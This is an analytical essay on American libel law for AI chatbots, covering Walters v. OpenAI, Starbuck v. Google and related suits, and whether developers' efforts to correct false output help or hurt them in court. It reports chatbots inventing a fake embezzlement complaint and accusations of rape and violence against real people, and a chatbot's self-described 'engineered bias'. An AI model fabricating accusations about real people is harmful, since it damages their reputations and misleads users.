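Henderson and colleagues warned in 2023 that a developer might face greater liability for trying to reduce false output than for doing nothing. American courts have decided very few libel cases about chatbots since then, but the rulings so far suggest the opposite. In apparently the only case where a judge has weighed evidence of a developer's care, the developer's efforts to reduce errors helped it win. In the main ruling against a developer, the plaintiff complained that the company had not corrected its model after his warning. Neither judge had to consider a developer whose own staff had found a particular falsehood before the chatbot repeated it, which is the situation where the risk of liability would most discourage developers from trying to reduce false output.

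### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights and is a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigations of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. He already had a copy of it and a press release about the case.

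Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then gave it only a web link in a new conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT replied one second later that it could not use the internet or read documents. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually summarized a lawsuit that did not exist, in which the foundation's founder accused Walters of embezzling its money. Walters (2025) added in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that ChatGPT had called him the foundation's former treasurer, accused him of doctoring bank statements to hide the theft, and supplied the full text of the invented complaint.

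Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. Walters sued in June 2023 without first telling OpenAI about the error. He and Riehl later tried to make ChatGPT repeat the accusation, but OpenAI said there was no evidence that it ever did.

OpenAI had warned Riehl, in its terms of use and on its sign-up page, that answers could be inaccurate. It also warned under the text box that ChatGPT might be wrong about "people, places, or facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

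In January 2024 a judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss *Walters v OpenAI* in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons. After discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds on 19 May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the grounds as independent, so OpenAI would have won on any one of them.

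Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link. She also held that Walters could not recover damages. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, which rebutted the presumption of harm that usually accompanies a false accusation of a crime. Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages because he had not asked for a correction.

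Neither holding would necessarily defeat the accountant's claim, because the bank manager had no court papers to compare with the chatbot's answer and the accountant lost a loan. OpenAI's third ground, that Walters could not prove fault, matters more for developers in general.

### How OpenAI's efforts counted

OpenAI's expert witness, Jules White, reported that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination in ChatGPT", citing its training on enormous amounts of data and fine-tuning with human feedback. He thought it nearly impossible to predict and prevent every such error. Walters offered no evidence to contradict him.

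To prove negligence under Georgia law, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would have done, and that OpenAI had done less. He offered evidence of neither. He wrote in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI had argued in its brief that his claim would also fail under the negligence standard. Cason accepted White's evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to avoid such mistakes.

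Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a chatbot it knew would invent facts. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability.

Because Walters was a public figure on gun rights, he also had to prove actual malice. He cited OpenAI's warnings as evidence against it, comparing the company to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. He also quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did. Cason required evidence that somebody at OpenAI had a way of knowing that the particular answer Riehl received would probably be false, and there was none. She also treated OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors and warn users as evidence against actual malice.

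Human feedback therefore helped OpenAI under both standards. In AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), the media-law scholar Clay Calvert praises the ruling for encouraging AI companies to reduce errors. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks little can be learned from such a weak case. He reads the opinion as implying that taking steps against false output categorically rules out actual malice. That would be a bad general rule, because a company can work hard to reduce errors overall and still knowingly leave one in place.

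Goldman also has doubts about judging care by industry standards. OpenAI is so large that it largely sets the standard it has to meet, while a smaller developer may have to explain why it did less. Litigants can also spend a lot of money arguing about what the standard is.

Despite its evidence of care, OpenAI still bore the cost of litigation, winning only after discovery and nearly two years after Walters sued. Correcting a model may help a developer win a lawsuit without making a suit less likely.

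All of OpenAI's evidence concerned its general efforts. Nobody at the company had seen the accusation against Walters before Riehl did, so there was no record of a rater marking it as false. The case shows that a judge may count human feedback as care, but not how a judge would treat such a record. Cason's test for actual malice also gives developers some reason not to look for false claims about particular people.

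### *Starbuck v. Google*

In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's case against Google, which concerns liability after a warning. The account below is Starbuck's.

In December 2023 Starbuck found that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and, when asked, would argue for his execution. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a correction. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. In February 2024, after he complained publicly again, she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. That month Google combined Bard with its newer model, Gemini. Starbuck later sent notices that reached Google's legal department on or after 31 July and 12 August 2025.

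Starbuck is suing over 22 answers that Google's AI produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after both notices. The answers included claims that he had raped a minor, stalked an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. Four included the claim that he took part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Google did not contend that any of the answers were true. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard's statements, but Bard's answers from 2023 are only background.

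Starbuck also alleges that Google built bias into its model and designed it to defame him. His evidence is that Google's AI "admitted" to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. In *Walters*, training was evidence of the developer's care, but here evidence of how Google shaped its model could help prove Starbuck's case.

Google argued that he had not adequately alleged harm, identified who received the answers, or alleged anything that suggested actual malice. Adams rejected all three arguments. Delaware requires only that a plaintiff's success be reasonably conceivable, which is closer to "possible" than the federal plausibility standard is.

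On the second argument, Starbuck relied partly on an AI output stating that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him from it. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe this output while rejecting what its AI had generated about him. Adams answered that she could not assume the AI's output was always false. She likewise declined to disregard its supposed confession of bias before discovery, though she called it "sensational".

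The chatbot's confession is poor evidence because a language model's account of its own design is another generated answer. It may be as false as the accusations, particularly if the user's questions suggested it. To win, Starbuck would have to show that the people at Google responsible for the answers acted with actual malice. Documents and testimony from those people would be much better evidence than anything the chatbot wrote.

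The notices are a stronger basis for Starbuck's claim, though Adams did not know their contents because neither side had filed them. She thought they might have identified the same 22 falsehoods, reached the people who could correct them, and produced no response. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers rather than its engineers and had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding authority that required him to contact the engineers or propose a fix at this stage.

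Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it. Cason had decided *Walters* after discovery, with evidence of exactly what Riehl saw, whereas Adams had no evidence of which disclaimers Google showed to whom. Walters also had not warned OpenAI or accused it of deliberate bias.

Adams ruled only on whether Starbuck's pleadings were sufficient, not on whether his factual claims were true. Walters won at the same stage but later lost. Adams also did not rule on Section 230, because Google did not raise it, or on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion.

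Sonnenberg's email is the closest the case comes to showing that intervening hurt Google, because it is written evidence that someone there knew about Starbuck's complaint and had failed to resolve it. But if nobody had answered Starbuck, his posts on X and his later notices would still exist, and Google's silence would have supported his accusation that it did nothing.

### Cases that have not produced a ruling on fault

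Starbuck's earlier lawsuit could have been a better test. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had also said he was at the Capitol riot. Meta had already tried to correct the claim after he complained, and Meta executive Joel Kaplan publicly apologized that the correction had not fixed the underlying cause. A judge might have had to decide whether a failed correction showed care or knowledge. But the parties settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

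*Wolf River v. Google* resembles the accountant's case more closely. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. He had sued other solar companies. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this kind of error "entity conflation". Wolf River says it lost customers, and if a court treats it as a private figure, it may need to prove only negligence. The parties first disputed whether the case belonged in state or federal court, and no judge appears to have ruled on whether Google was at fault.

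A man sued Microsoft after Bing conflated him with a convicted namesake. A federal judge sent his claim to private arbitration in 2024, so this case did not produce a public ruling on fault either.

Settlements and arbitration make it risky to generalize from the existing rulings. A company has good reason to settle before a judge reads records showing that it knew about a falsehood, but good reason to fight a plaintiff who admits he suffered no harm. Published decisions could therefore favor developers even if correcting their models often hurt them in negotiations. But a settlement does not prove that the records were damaging, since companies also settle to save money or avoid publicity.

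Some plaintiffs sue over a chatbot's design instead of a false statement. *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) covers that month's cases about "Defective Chatbots" alongside the one about "Defamatory ChatGPT". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims continue and treated the app as a product insofar as her claims concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In a design case, a missing safeguard can be the defect, so a developer that does less to control its model risks liability. The accountant would have trouble using this approach, because the First Amendment's fault requirements for libel would probably still apply even if he called the false accusation a design defect.

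No developer appears to have invoked Section 230(c)(2) to defend its own model's output. OpenAI cited no statutes except Georgia's in its summary-judgment brief, and Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment in its motion to dismiss Garcia's claims. Companies may prefer to win on ordinary libel law rather than try an untested defense and risk a loss that later plaintiffs would cite.

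### Knowledge, notice and failure to act

Plaintiffs in these cases have tried to prove fault by showing that the developer knew its model made mistakes, that it knew about a particular falsehood, or that it did nothing after finding out.

A developer's general knowledge that its model can make errors has the least value as evidence. In *Walters* it proved neither negligence nor actual malice. The accountant would need something more specific, such as evidence that other developers had adopted an effective check that this one left out.

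Notice of a specific falsehood can come from outside the company, as Starbuck's complaints did, or from its own staff. A letter from the accused person shows that he disputes the accusation, but not that it is false, since guilty people write such letters too. Courts do not treat a denial alone as proof that a publisher knew a statement was wrong. A rater who has searched the court records and found no conviction has better evidence that the accusation is false. A company's own corrections can therefore be stronger evidence than a complaint that it knew of the falsehood, as Henderson and colleagues feared.

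A developer may know that an accusation is false without knowing that its chatbot will make it. Unlike an editor who prints a story she knows to be false, nobody at an AI company chooses to send a particular answer to a user. If the developer's staff marked the accusation as false and added a rule to block it, they may have honestly believed that the chatbot would not repeat it. That belief would be a good reply to a charge of recklessness, unless the company's own tests had shown that the rule often failed. No court seems to have ruled on this argument, which could determine whether careful developers' records put them at much risk of liability.

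A developer that **fails to act after notice** can no longer give that reply. The classic libel cases are of limited help here. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the newspaper's refusal to retract an advertisement was not adequate evidence of actual malice, which concerns what a publisher knew when it published. A newspaper refuses a retraction after the story has appeared, but a chatbot may write the same accusation again for someone else after the notice. The timing therefore matters in Starbuck's complaint, where all 22 answers came after his two notices to Google's legal department. If he can prove that the notices covered the same accusations and that the responsible people ignored them, Google will be worse off for having done nothing.

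A failed correction falls between those situations. In a negligence case, it should usually help the developer, because trying to correct the model is better evidence of care than not trying. In an actual malice case, the result may depend on whether the people responsible believed the correction had worked.

### Repairs after the harm

Evidence law already addresses the fear that a repair will be treated as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later measure that would have made the injury less likely to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective design or the need for a warning. If a customer falls on a shop's stairs and the owner then installs a handrail, the customer cannot use the handrail to prove that the owner had been careless. Without the rule, owners might not install handrails. "Culpable conduct" seems broad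 enough to include actual malice. Libel cases often go to state courts, which apply their own rules of evidence, but Georgia and Delaware have versions of Rule 407.

Suppose the chatbot accuses the accountant in March and the developer adds a rule to its filter in April. Under Rule 407, the accountant cannot use the April rule to prove that the developer was at fault in March. If the chatbot repeats the accusation to a prospective client in May, Rule 407 does not exclude the April rule as evidence of fault for that injury, because the developer added it before the injury occurred.

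A chatbot can repeat a libel for months, whereas a shop's stairs usually injure one customer at a time. The 22 answers in Starbuck's case span about nine weeks. A correction halfway through would have come after some answers and before others, so a judge would have to tell the jury to consider it only for the later ones.

The rule excludes the repair but not necessarily the investigation that led to it. Many courts admit tests and reports made after an accident, because a report alone does not make anyone safer. A developer's written findings about its model's errors therefore put it at more legal risk than the fix does. The accountant might be able to use an internal memo from April concluding that the model often invented thefts by accountants, even though he could not use the filter rule that followed.

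A plaintiff can also use a later repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the developer disputes that a precaution was feasible, proving that it was. Developers' experts are likely to raise feasibility themselves. White reported in *Walters* that it was "not technically feasible" for a developer to monitor the factual accuracy of its model's answers as they appeared. If a company made that argument and had since added such a check, the plaintiff could ask to show the jury evidence of the check. The company could avoid this by conceding that the check was possible and arguing that it had taken reasonable care without one.
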